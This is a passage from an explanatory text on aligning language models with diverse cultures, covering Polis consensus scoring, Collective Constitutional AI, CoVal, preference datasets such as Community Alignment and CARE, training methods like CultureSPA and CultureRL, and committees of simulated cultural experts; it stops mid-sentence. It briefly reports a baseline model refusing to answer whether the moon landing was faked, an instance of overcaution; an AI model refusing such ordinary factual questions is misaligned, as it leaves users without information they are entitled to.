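Polis, an online deliberation tool, offers a way to look for common ground. Participants submit statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for scoring a statement. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agree and $N_g$ people in that group vote, the score is

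$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

The symbol $\prod$ means that the software multiplies the groups' results together. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator gives a group with no votes a neutral value of one half.

Suppose communities A and B vote on two statements about how a model should answer the question about the mother, and Polis identifies the communities as its two groups.

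| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Overall | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise taking the parent in | 80 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 82% | 81/92 × 3/12 | 0.22 |
| 2. First ask what the parent wants | 60 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 67% | 61/92 × 8/12 | 0.44 |

Statement 1 has more support overall, but statement 2 scores twice as high. Because the software multiplies support across groups, a statement can score low if one small group strongly opposes it, even if everyone else supports it.

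This protection depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had split the same 100 people into two mixed halves. If 41 of the 50 people in each half agreed with statement 1, and 33 in one half and 34 in the other agreed with statement 2, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.44, and statement 1 would win again. Polis forms its groups from votes, so members of a small faith who vote like their neighbours on most statements won't form their own group, and their shared objection to one statement will have little effect on its score. A developer who wants to protect particular communities could define the groups in advance and apply the same formula.

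### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to hold a public vote on a model's principles. They built on Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, called a constitution, and its choices replace many human preference comparisons. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

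The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not cover race. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news.

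Polis found two opinion groups. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in each group. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

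Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the public's principles by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

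However, the public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is consistent with its principles of impartiality. People who want a model to be impartial don't necessarily want it to share their opinions, so a comparison with survey answers can't show whether a model behaves as the public wishes.

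*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a principle needed strong support in both opinion groups. But a community that makes up 2 per cent of the population would be too small to block a principle unless the software identified it as a group. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which is where cultures are most likely to differ.

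### OpenAI's collective alignment

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the choices, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. The average could also hide much lower agreement in one country.

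OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The immediate result was a revised set of rules, so this project offers no before-and-after comparison of models, unlike the work by Huang and colleagues.

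*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released in January 2026, kept more of the disagreement. It contains about 15,000 of the participants' criteria for 986 prompts, in two versions. The full version includes criteria that contradict one another. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

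In a test on new answers, the two versions matched the crowd's order for 75 and 76 per cent of pairs. The core version may still have lost something important, because the test compared it with an average of everyone's rankings, and a criterion that matters to only a few people would barely affect that average.

In 2026, Anthropic also described early conversations with religious, philosophical and cultural communities, which it hopes might inform the constitution of its model Claude. According to AI Spectrum India, participants came from more than 15 traditions. Conversations can bring out reasons that votes don't record, but Anthropic still decides which reasons to act on.

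### Limits on every voting rule

A better voting rule can't remove all these difficulties. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
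- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda score breaks the second condition. In the example with three answers, "ask her" beat "take her in" only because the care home was also a candidate. Without the care home, "take her in" wins by 55 to 45. This matters because the candidates usually come from a language model, which may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and only one version of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but it requires a definition of close resemblance.

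Majority voting has a different problem. Suppose three equally large communities rank the answers like this:

- Take her in, ask her, care home.
- Ask her, care home, take her in.
- Care home, take her in, ask her.

Two thirds of people prefer taking her in to asking, two thirds prefer asking to the care home, and two thirds prefer the care home to taking her in. Each answer loses to another, so no answer is the majority's favourite. Some newer training methods deal with this by having the model alternate between answers at random. Here, it would give each one a third of the time, which is fair to the communities but leaves each user's advice to chance.

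Reward models can even break the first condition. The same weights score every answer, so adjusting them to fit other comparisons can reverse the ranking of a pair on which everyone agrees. Halpern and colleagues prove this for simple linear reward models and cite later work that extends the result to more complex ones.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If 60 people slightly prefer an answer that 40 others find deeply insulting, the data show only a 60–40 split. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person instead of one are enough to estimate how preferences vary across the population. Hitzig and colleagues asked people directly how strongly they felt, using ratings from −10 to 10, although different people may use such a scale differently.

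### Deliberation and the moral graph

Voting takes people's opinions as fixed. Deliberation, as in a citizens' assembly, gives them time to hear one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds. Confident speakers can dominate the discussion, though, and deliberation costs more per person than voting, so few developers could use it for thousands of questions.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to do some of this online with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult prompts, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering it, and summarised the result on a "values card", meant to be more specific than a slogan or a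 word like "honesty". Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. They judged whether the person had become wiser, either by understanding better what had mattered all along or by balancing it with something else. When a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more than one from a low-ranked value.

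This can help people with relevant experience. Sixty participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one topic. Participants also rated the process more highly than comparable groups rated Polis, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph.

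Much of the agreement may come from how the process works. GPT-4 wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have responded to a persuasive story. A majority still decided each arrow, and the researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures. Two religious traditions might each see a move towards their own teaching as a gain in wisdom, and the arrows would then point in opposite directions. For such conflicts, the researchers suggest separate models or a vote.

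### When a local norm conflicts with someone's rights

The hardest conflicts arise when one person bears the burden of a custom that others support. Suppose that in community A, when a man takes in his mother, his wife leaves her job to nurse his mother. Advising him to take his mother in then also determines his wife's future. Eighty of the 90 people in A may agree with the advice while most of the wives are among the ten who don't. Polis might not identify the wives as a group, and a model steered towards "the culture of A" would probably repeat the majority's view.

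Universalists hold that some rights belong to every person, whatever their community's customs. Their best argument is that the wife did not choose the custom, and its popularity among people who benefit from it gives her no reason to accept it. People within a community also dispute its customs, so a model that defers to "the local norm" favours whoever has the power to define it. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 1999 that women, especially younger women, need full representation when a group negotiates over its rights, because the group's leaders are mostly older men.

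Pluralists hold that there are many reasonable ways to live and that no single list of values ranks them all, but they can still reject some customs. Their best argument is that a right such as equality needs interpretation, and that a company on another continent is badly placed to interpret it for community A. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned against basing it only on the values of Western Europe and America. Outsiders may also overlook what a custom protects. A care home lets the wife keep her job, but it may leave the mother lonely, and the wife may value her role in the family more than the job.

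The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, offers a partial solution. He argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. This doesn't settle whether the people a custom burdens must be among those who consider it fair. Universalists have the stronger case on this point, because a majority can't consent on the wife's behalf.

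One prompt in CoVal asks about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" (polygyny is the marriage of one man to several women). Some participants wanted a factual reply with no moral or religious commentary, others wanted the model to point out patriarchal power, and others asked for the Islamic context. The core version requires a neutral tone, evidence for the advantages and a mention of the effects on gender equality, but it drops the Islamic context.

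This is a sensible compromise for a question about economics, because the reader learns about the custom's disadvantages for women without a lecture. It would work poorly if a woman in such a marriage asked how to leave it. She would need practical help, and a neutral account of the custom's advantages could discourage her from seeking it.

A developer can therefore let a community's experts decide how a model describes their customs and manners, while limiting what it helps one person do to another. In the example, the model could explain to the son why his relatives expect his wife to nurse his mother, and suggest that he ask what each woman wants. It should refuse to help him threaten his wife, and it should help her if she asks how to say no. To find where such limits are needed, the developer should interview the wives separately and record their answers separately, so that the majority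 can't outvote them.

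## Prompting and training a model with cultural judgements

Once developers have decided which cultural judgements a model should act on, they can prompt the model or train it to do so. The simplest method is to name a culture or state a norm in the prompt, which developers can undo by deleting a sentence. A trained model may follow a norm without a reminder, but training takes many more judgements, and their influence is harder to remove.

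### Naming the culture in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model, usually in the system prompt, to answer like people from a particular country. It requires no input from cultural experts and costs almost nothing to run.

*The American Ghost in the Machine*, published in December 2025, measures the effect of naming a country in the prompt, using eight models and six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States). Each model answered the 24 questions of a Hofstede survey 50 times for each country, and another 50 times with no country named. The researchers turned the average answers into Hofstede's six scores and added up the distances between these and the country's real scores, so a total of zero would be a perfect match.

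When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming the country brought seven of the eight closer to their targets overall. DeepSeek V3.1's distance across the six countries fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 got worse overall, moving farther from five of the six countries.

The effect also varied by country. Added up over the eight models, the distance from India fell from 1,276 to 991, and the distances from Japan, China and the United States fell by 13 to 19 per cent. The distance from Iran rose by about 4 per cent, and the distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489. Every model that answered as a French person gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. Their combined distance from the United States was 909 points, down from 1,028 when no country was named.

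Llama 3.1 accounts for 108 of the 179 points in the French increase. It began only 82 points from France and ended at 189. GPT-4 added 29 points, and the other six models together added 42. The prompt mostly failed to help those six. Llama's small starting distance may mean little, because a model that picks middling answers to every question will be fairly close to many countries.

The survey is also a coarse measure. On ten of its 24 questions, the average answer barely changed with the model or the country, so each Hofstede score depended largely on one or two questions.

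### Letting software choose the wording

Software can search for better prompt wording. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) did this with DSPy, a software package that optimises the text of prompts. One model proposes instructions, the model under test answers ten survey questions with each instruction, and the software keeps the instruction that brings the answers closest to real people's.

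To measure closeness, the researchers placed countries and models on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. The software looks for the instruction $\theta$ with the smallest average distance:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \lVert \mu_c(\theta) - \nu_c \rVert$$

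Here $C$ is the set of countries used for tuning, $\mu_c(\theta)$ is the model's position when it answers for country $c$, and $\nu_c$ is the position of that country's people. The people contribute through their old survey answers. The researchers tuned the instruction on four fifths of the countries and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until every country had been in the test group.

The table compares results with no cultural prompt, with the handwritten prompt "You are a citizen of [country]", and with the best of four ways of running the optimiser. Lower values are better.

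| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten line alone cut the distance by 29 to 56 per cent. Optimisation improved on it for four of the five models, but only when a large model proposed the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the optimiser did worse than the handwritten line for three of the five.

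The prompts were tested on new countries, but with the same ten questions used to optimise them, so the results don't show that the prompts would help with other questions. Quite different sets of answers can also share the same point on a two-dimensional map. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map doesn't necessarily mean more suitable behaviour in open-ended use.

In both studies, the prompt named a country but included no other expert knowledge. Arif and colleagues got much better advice from models when they also stated the relevant norm. To get that benefit, a developer needs someone who knows the norms and a way to find the right one for each question, since no prompt can hold them all.

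### Why comparisons need answers that differ

Preference comparisons can teach a model what people want only if the answers on offer differ in a way that matters to them.

Suppose Leila and Tom each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Leila would like an answer that draws on her faith, and Tom would prefer one that doesn't mention religion. The chatbot offers them both the same four answers, which all recommend rest, time and talking to friends. Leila and Tom both pick the shortest. Their choices make it look as if they want the same thing, and a model trained on those choices will learn to be brief. The training will neither encourage nor discourage a feature that all four answers share.

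Sampling more answers from the same model helps surprisingly little. If the model mentions faith in 4 per cent of its answers, the chance that at least one of four answers does so is

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$$

so about 85 per cent of such comparisons can't reveal what Leila wants.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that real models behave much like this one. The team, mostly at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between a standard Llama answer, a balanced answer and answers that the researchers had picked to represent opposite values. In every country, people's choices varied widely across traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values.

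The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained at least one that expressed survival values. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably increase the variety of values.

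### From PRISM to Community Alignment

These findings cast doubt on earlier preference data. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, 473 of whom make up balanced samples from the United States and Britain. Participants talked with 21 models, often about values. Only 1 per cent of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call PRISM the most diverse open dataset of its kind before their own, but its answers came from models that mostly reflect the same outlook.

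To fix this, the researchers have one model write all four answers together and instruct it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because the model is less likely to write a secular answer once it has already written one. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent.

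To test whether the variety helps training, the researchers took PRISM's opening questions and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted an assigned value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices, then had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models fitted the value better than the originals. The trained models won about 70 to 90 per cent of these comparisons when the choices came from the varied answers, but only about half, no better than chance, when they came from PRISM's own answers.

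The team then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, participants chose among three deliberately varied answers and one standard Llama answer. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and participants explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so a developer can see where people from the same country disagree. Good data of this kind are expensive, as participants earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

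The training experiment shows that a model can learn a preference when the answers vary. It doesn't show that Brazilians or Indians would like the result, since GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. The range of values also depends on what the model generates, so people can't choose an answer it never produces, even if many would have preferred it. Cultural experts could write the missing answers and add them to the set.

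### The CARE preference dataset

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) relied on native speakers at more stages. Their CARE preference dataset, which is unrelated to the CARE Principles, contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers, most of them from nine language models. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers gathered the questions and rated the answers from 1 to 10.

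The researchers first searched existing datasets but found little about culture. Of 14,210 Arabic entries in Aya, a large multilingual training set, only 457 were relevant. Native speakers studying abroad therefore wrote 646 more questions about norms and everyday habits. They looked for ideas in social media posts about culture shock. This is a clever way to find knowledge that people at home take for granted, although it favours habits that surprise travellers.

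The researchers trained four models with Direct Preference Optimization, pairing the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one. They tested the models on 150 other questions per culture, with the answers again rated on a ten-point scale. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
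| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, most by less than half a point. General preference data helped less, though it had 3 to 17 times as many examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural knowledge gain more from training. Their scores support this only in part, because Llama and Mistral both started low, but Llama gained the most and Mistral hardly changed.

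The small number of raters is a bigger concern, because two people can't represent every Arab country. Nine more speakers rated a sample of the answers and agreed closely with the first group, but only one of the nine was Arab. Close agreement among so few people could mean the answers are widely shared, or just that the raters have similar backgrounds.

### Training on a model's own answers

Some researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by using what a model already knows. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, call their method CultureSPA. It has four steps:

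1. Llama 3 8B writes about 13,000 new survey questions, using 260 questions from the World Values Survey as examples.
2. It answers each question once with no country named, and then once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers keep an answer only if naming the country changed it.
4. They train the model on the 62,127 answers that remain.

They then compared the model's answers with the most common answer in each country. If $a_i$ is the country's answer to question $i$, $r_i$ is the model's, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance, the score is

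$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

Naming the country in the prompt raised the model's average score from 62.29 to 66.22, and training raised it further to 68.01. The highest score came from a version of training in which the model was asked to consider how cultures relate to one another when it wrote its training answers. Ordinary training gave 67.29. The untrained model scored 67.50 when given the same request in its prompt, so most of the gain was available without training.

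Training didn't add information about any culture, because the model's answers as a Kenyan were its own guesses. The method can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, as happened with taarof when the prompts were in Persian, but it can't supply a custom missing from the training text. Step 3 also risks keeping stereotypes, because they too change an answer when the prompt names a country and so would pass the filter.

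### Training on simulated social scenes

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CLCA, a method meant to imitate how people learn most of their manners from other people. Two copies of a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play characters in a scene, each with a private goal. The researchers adapted the scenes to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, for example by moving a conversation from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. GPT-4 filters out poor conversations, and a model labels what each speaker intends and whether a social expectation explains it. Smaller models then train on both the conversations and the labels.

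The researchers tested the result on 44 World Values Survey questions, which each model answered as 1,000 different people per country. They measured the gap between the model's answers and the survey's with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

Here $P_i(k)$ is the share of the model's answers to question $i$ that chose option $k$, $Q_i(k)$ is the share of real respondents who chose it, and $M$ is the number of questions. The result is zero when the model's shares match the respondents' shares on every question.

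Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.601 to 0.511, where a lower score means closer to the survey. Five other models improved by 0.005 to 0.043, and Qwen 2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488. Qwen was still closer to the survey than the best-trained Llama, so a developer might gain more by choosing a different model than by training.

As a check, the researchers trained Llama on conversations about mathematics. This reduced the gap to 0.582, an improvement about a fifth as large as the one the social scenes produced. Some of the benefit therefore came from extra training of any kind. The intention labels had almost no effect alone, but they clearly increased the effect of the conversations.

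The characters in these scenes are simulated experts. Llama generated their behaviour from its training text, guided by country profiles and two theories, including Hofstede's, that rank countries on a few dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations may contain stereotypes, and describe members of a culture as the real experts on it. They suggest adding real conversations, but nobody had yet tested the effect of doing so.

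### Rewarding answers that fit a written norm

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) teaches models cultural norms through reinforcement learning. The researchers selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries' most common answers differed and which GPT-4o judged to concern values. They turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement. One of Iraq's norms, for example, is that adult children have a strong duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

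During training, the model writes several answers to a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares each with the country's norms on that subject. An answer earns +1 if it supports a norm, −1 if it contradicts one, and 0 if it does neither. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

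Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so the adjusted values are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last one much less likely. It also makes the third answer, which is evasive, slightly less likely, which discourages evasion.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 500 questions for each of nine countries. They used a survey test to score how closely the model's spread of answers matched each country's, with 100 meaning an exact match. Separate models for each country averaged about 80, up from 72 before training. Iraq's score rose most, from 71 to 86.

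The norms reflect real people's answers, but only the most common ones. If 51 per cent of a country's respondents hold a view, the method rewards that view and penalizes its opposite. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human markers on 81 per cent of 101 examples for China.

The five projects differ most in who supplied the cultural judgements that trained the model.

| Project | Who judged what fits a culture | What people contributed | Scale or equipment |
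|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Choices and written reasons | 233,319 comparisons |
| CARE preference dataset | Nine native speakers, with nine more as a check | Questions and ratings | Eight graphics processors |
| CultureSPA | The model itself | Survey questions to imitate | One graphics processor |
| CLCA | A larger model, filtered by GPT-4 | Nothing new | A small set of extra weights for each model |
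| CultureRL | GPT-4o-mini, using norms from a survey | Old survey answers | Two graphics processors |

### When several cultures share one model

Training one model on several cultures can blur them. The "OK" hand sign means that all is well in the United States but is offensive in Turkey. Suppose that 900 American examples call the sign harmless, 100 Turkish examples call it rude, and none of them mentions a country. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers "harmless", training minimises

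$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The model would therefore reassure nine Turkish users out of ten. Naming the country in each example lets the model learn both answers, but the two still share the same weights, so training on one can shift the other.

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CultureManager, which gives each culture a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The main model, given a special prompt, acts as a router that picks the culture most relevant to the user's text, or uses no adapter if none fits. The router chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks, though less often on spam, which contains fewer cultural clues. Committees of simulated experts need a similar router.

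The researchers tested CultureManager on moderation tasks such as detecting hate speech in Arabic and abusive language in Turkish. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. With CultureManager, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 31 to 57 in Arabic, from 30 to 50 in Chinese and from 44 to 62 in Turkish, with smaller gains in Spanish and Bengali. Prompting the model to reason like an anthropologist did almost as well in Arabic (56) but slightly reduced the Chinese score.

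It is less clear that the separation caused these gains. The researchers also trained models on survey data, either for one culture at a time or for all five together, which gives 20 comparisons across two methods and two sets of tests. Joint training scored lower in 11 and higher in nine. They report a larger loss when they trained one model on CultureManager's own data for all the cultures.

Other projects found advantages in mixing cultures. CultureSPA scored 67.29 with one joint model and 66.75 with separate models. When Guo and colleagues added questions about foreign cultures, the score on local culture rose from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic. With CultureRL, joint training improved survey results for eight of the nine countries but worsened moderation results for seven.

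One possible explanation is that CultureSPA's prompts always name the country, so the model doesn't have to infer which culture's answer to give. In the moderation tasks, it receives only a message and has to infer the culture from that. Interference would then be a problem mainly when the prompt doesn't specify the culture.

A router also has to infer the user's culture. The Indonesian host who asks in English about a birthday present, without mentioning Indonesia, gives no sign of their culture, so the router would probably choose no adapter and the host would get the default advice. A Turkish family in Germany poses a different difficulty, because the router can pick only one culture at a time.

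People had little part in making CultureManager's adapters. GPT-4o wrote the search queries, summarised the web pages and turned them into about 1,000 examples per culture, which no person checked. One example marks as true the statement that German companies follow rules strictly, a generalisation that a German reviewer might have questioned.

### Whether the gains carry over to new situations

A developer can't train a model on every situation, so a method is more useful if its effects extend to cases left out of training. Bagheri Nezhad, who reviewed more than 50 papers, concludes that gains depend on locally grounded data and on how researchers frame the task. The experiments from 2026 are more detailed because they test several kinds of unfamiliar case.

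Generalising to new countries seems to be the easiest. Eren and colleagues' optimised prompts usually worked for countries outside the tuning set, though on the same ten questions.

Training a model on survey answers does not reliably improve its performance on practical tasks. Knowing how important Turks consider family, for example, is apparently little help in identifying abusive Turkish comments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one country's survey answers at a time and then gave it the moderation tasks. It did better than the untrained model in four of the five languages, but its Chinese score fell from 30 to 23. Examples in the format of the task produced higher scores in all five. The researchers repeated the test in two languages with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and survey training lowered the Arabic score from 65 to 63 and raised the Bengali score from 33 to 37.

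Although CultureRL's training questions came from survey material, its average moderation score rose from 41 to 48. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reached only 43. Rewarding a model for any answer that fits a norm may teach it something more general than training it to copy set answers.

Free conversation is the most relevant test for a chatbot, but the evidence from it is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions about values from PRISM and had GPT-4o compare CultureRL's answers with those of the ordinarily fine-tuned models. GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers for most countries. In two examples the researchers examined, both models chose the majority's answer on the related survey questions, but the ordinarily fine-tuned one gave long, neutral replies in conversation. A good survey score therefore didn't guarantee that a model would express the same values in conversation.

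However, GPT-4o judged the answers against the same survey norms that had guided CultureRL's training, so it tested whether the model had learned those norms, not whether its advice was good. One question was whether people who have cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. That fits the majority's view, but it doesn't account for a person's reason for cutting off their family, which may be serious.

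None of these three studies from 2026 had people from the countries concerned judge the trained models' replies. A developer with a panel of experts could do this fairly cheaply. It could hold back every question about one part of life, such as funerals, and train the model on the rest. Members of the community would then compare the trained model's replies about funerals with those of the untrained model given a good prompt, without knowing which was which.

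## Committees of simulated cultural experts

Zhang and colleagues' CultureManager picks one culture for each message. Other researchers have several simulated experts answer the same question, each for a different culture. Another model selects the experts and merges their answers into a single reply. Researchers call these models, which each have their own task, *agents*.

A developer can add a country to a committee like this by adding an expert. But human panels are useful because their members know different things, and it isn't obvious that simulated experts do.

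### From question to answer in six steps

Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Many Shores*, describe a committee that covers 20 countries. One of their test questions asks whether being a housewife can be as fulfilling as having a career. The system handles it like this:

1. It turns the user's profile, including region, age, social class and answers to a values survey, into an *embedding*. This is a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists.
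2. A model checks whether the question is culturally sensitive. This one scored 8 out of 10.
3. A model extracts the topics most likely to cause misunderstanding, such as gender roles.
4. A planner combines the topics with the profile and lists the relevant cultures.
5. A router picks up to five experts whose embeddings lie closest to the result, and each expert answers the question.
6. A composer merges the answers into one short reply, of at most 200 words for example.

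The router chose experts for the United States, India, Japan, China and the Philippines. The merged reply associated the United States with personal autonomy, India with family harmony and Japan with a balance of tradition and modernity. The part on the Philippines contained little more than the statement that the answer depends on context. A user in Manila would learn almost nothing about Filipino views from the reply, most of which is about other countries.

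The profile is an advantage, however, because it includes the user's region. The Indonesian host who forgets to mention Indonesia could still get Indonesian advice.

### How the router chooses

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the topic is at (0.2, 0.8) and the user is at (0.6, 0.4). If both count equally, the router averages them and gets (0.4, 0.6). It then measures how far each expert is from that point by adding up the differences in the two numbers.

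| Expert | Position | Distance | Weight if the router picks two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | Not chosen |

If $d_j$ is the distance of expert $j$, the weights come from

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{-d_\ell}}$$

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The weights may have little effect on the reply. The composer receives the experts' answers with a label for each culture, and Feng and colleagues mention weighted merging only as a possible extension.

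If even the nearest expert is too far from the user, the router sorts the experts into clusters, finds the cluster whose centre is closest to the user, and picks the experts nearest to that centre. Suppose the limit in the example is 0.1, so that A is too far away, and the clustering puts A and C together with a centre at (0.7, 0.3). The user is closer to this centre than to B. A and C are each 0.4 from the centre and B is 1.2 away, so the router now picks A and C.

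C, previously the worst match, has now replaced B because the fallback depends only on the user, not the topic. This may be a sensible last resort, but it means the user's question no longer affects who answers it.

### What the alignment score counts

Feng and colleagues tested the system with 100 simulated user profiles. IBM's Granite 3.3 wrote all the experts' answers as well as the final replies, and no person rated them. The average "cultural alignment" score rose from 0.208 with a single model to 0.820 with the system, and the average delay rose from 5.8 to 44.9 seconds.

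The profiles are adapted from an earlier set that began with United States census data. The one profile shown in the paper describes a 95-year-old white Democrat from an English-speaking household. It's therefore unclear how well the others represent people in Kenya or Vietnam.

The alignment score is a proportion:

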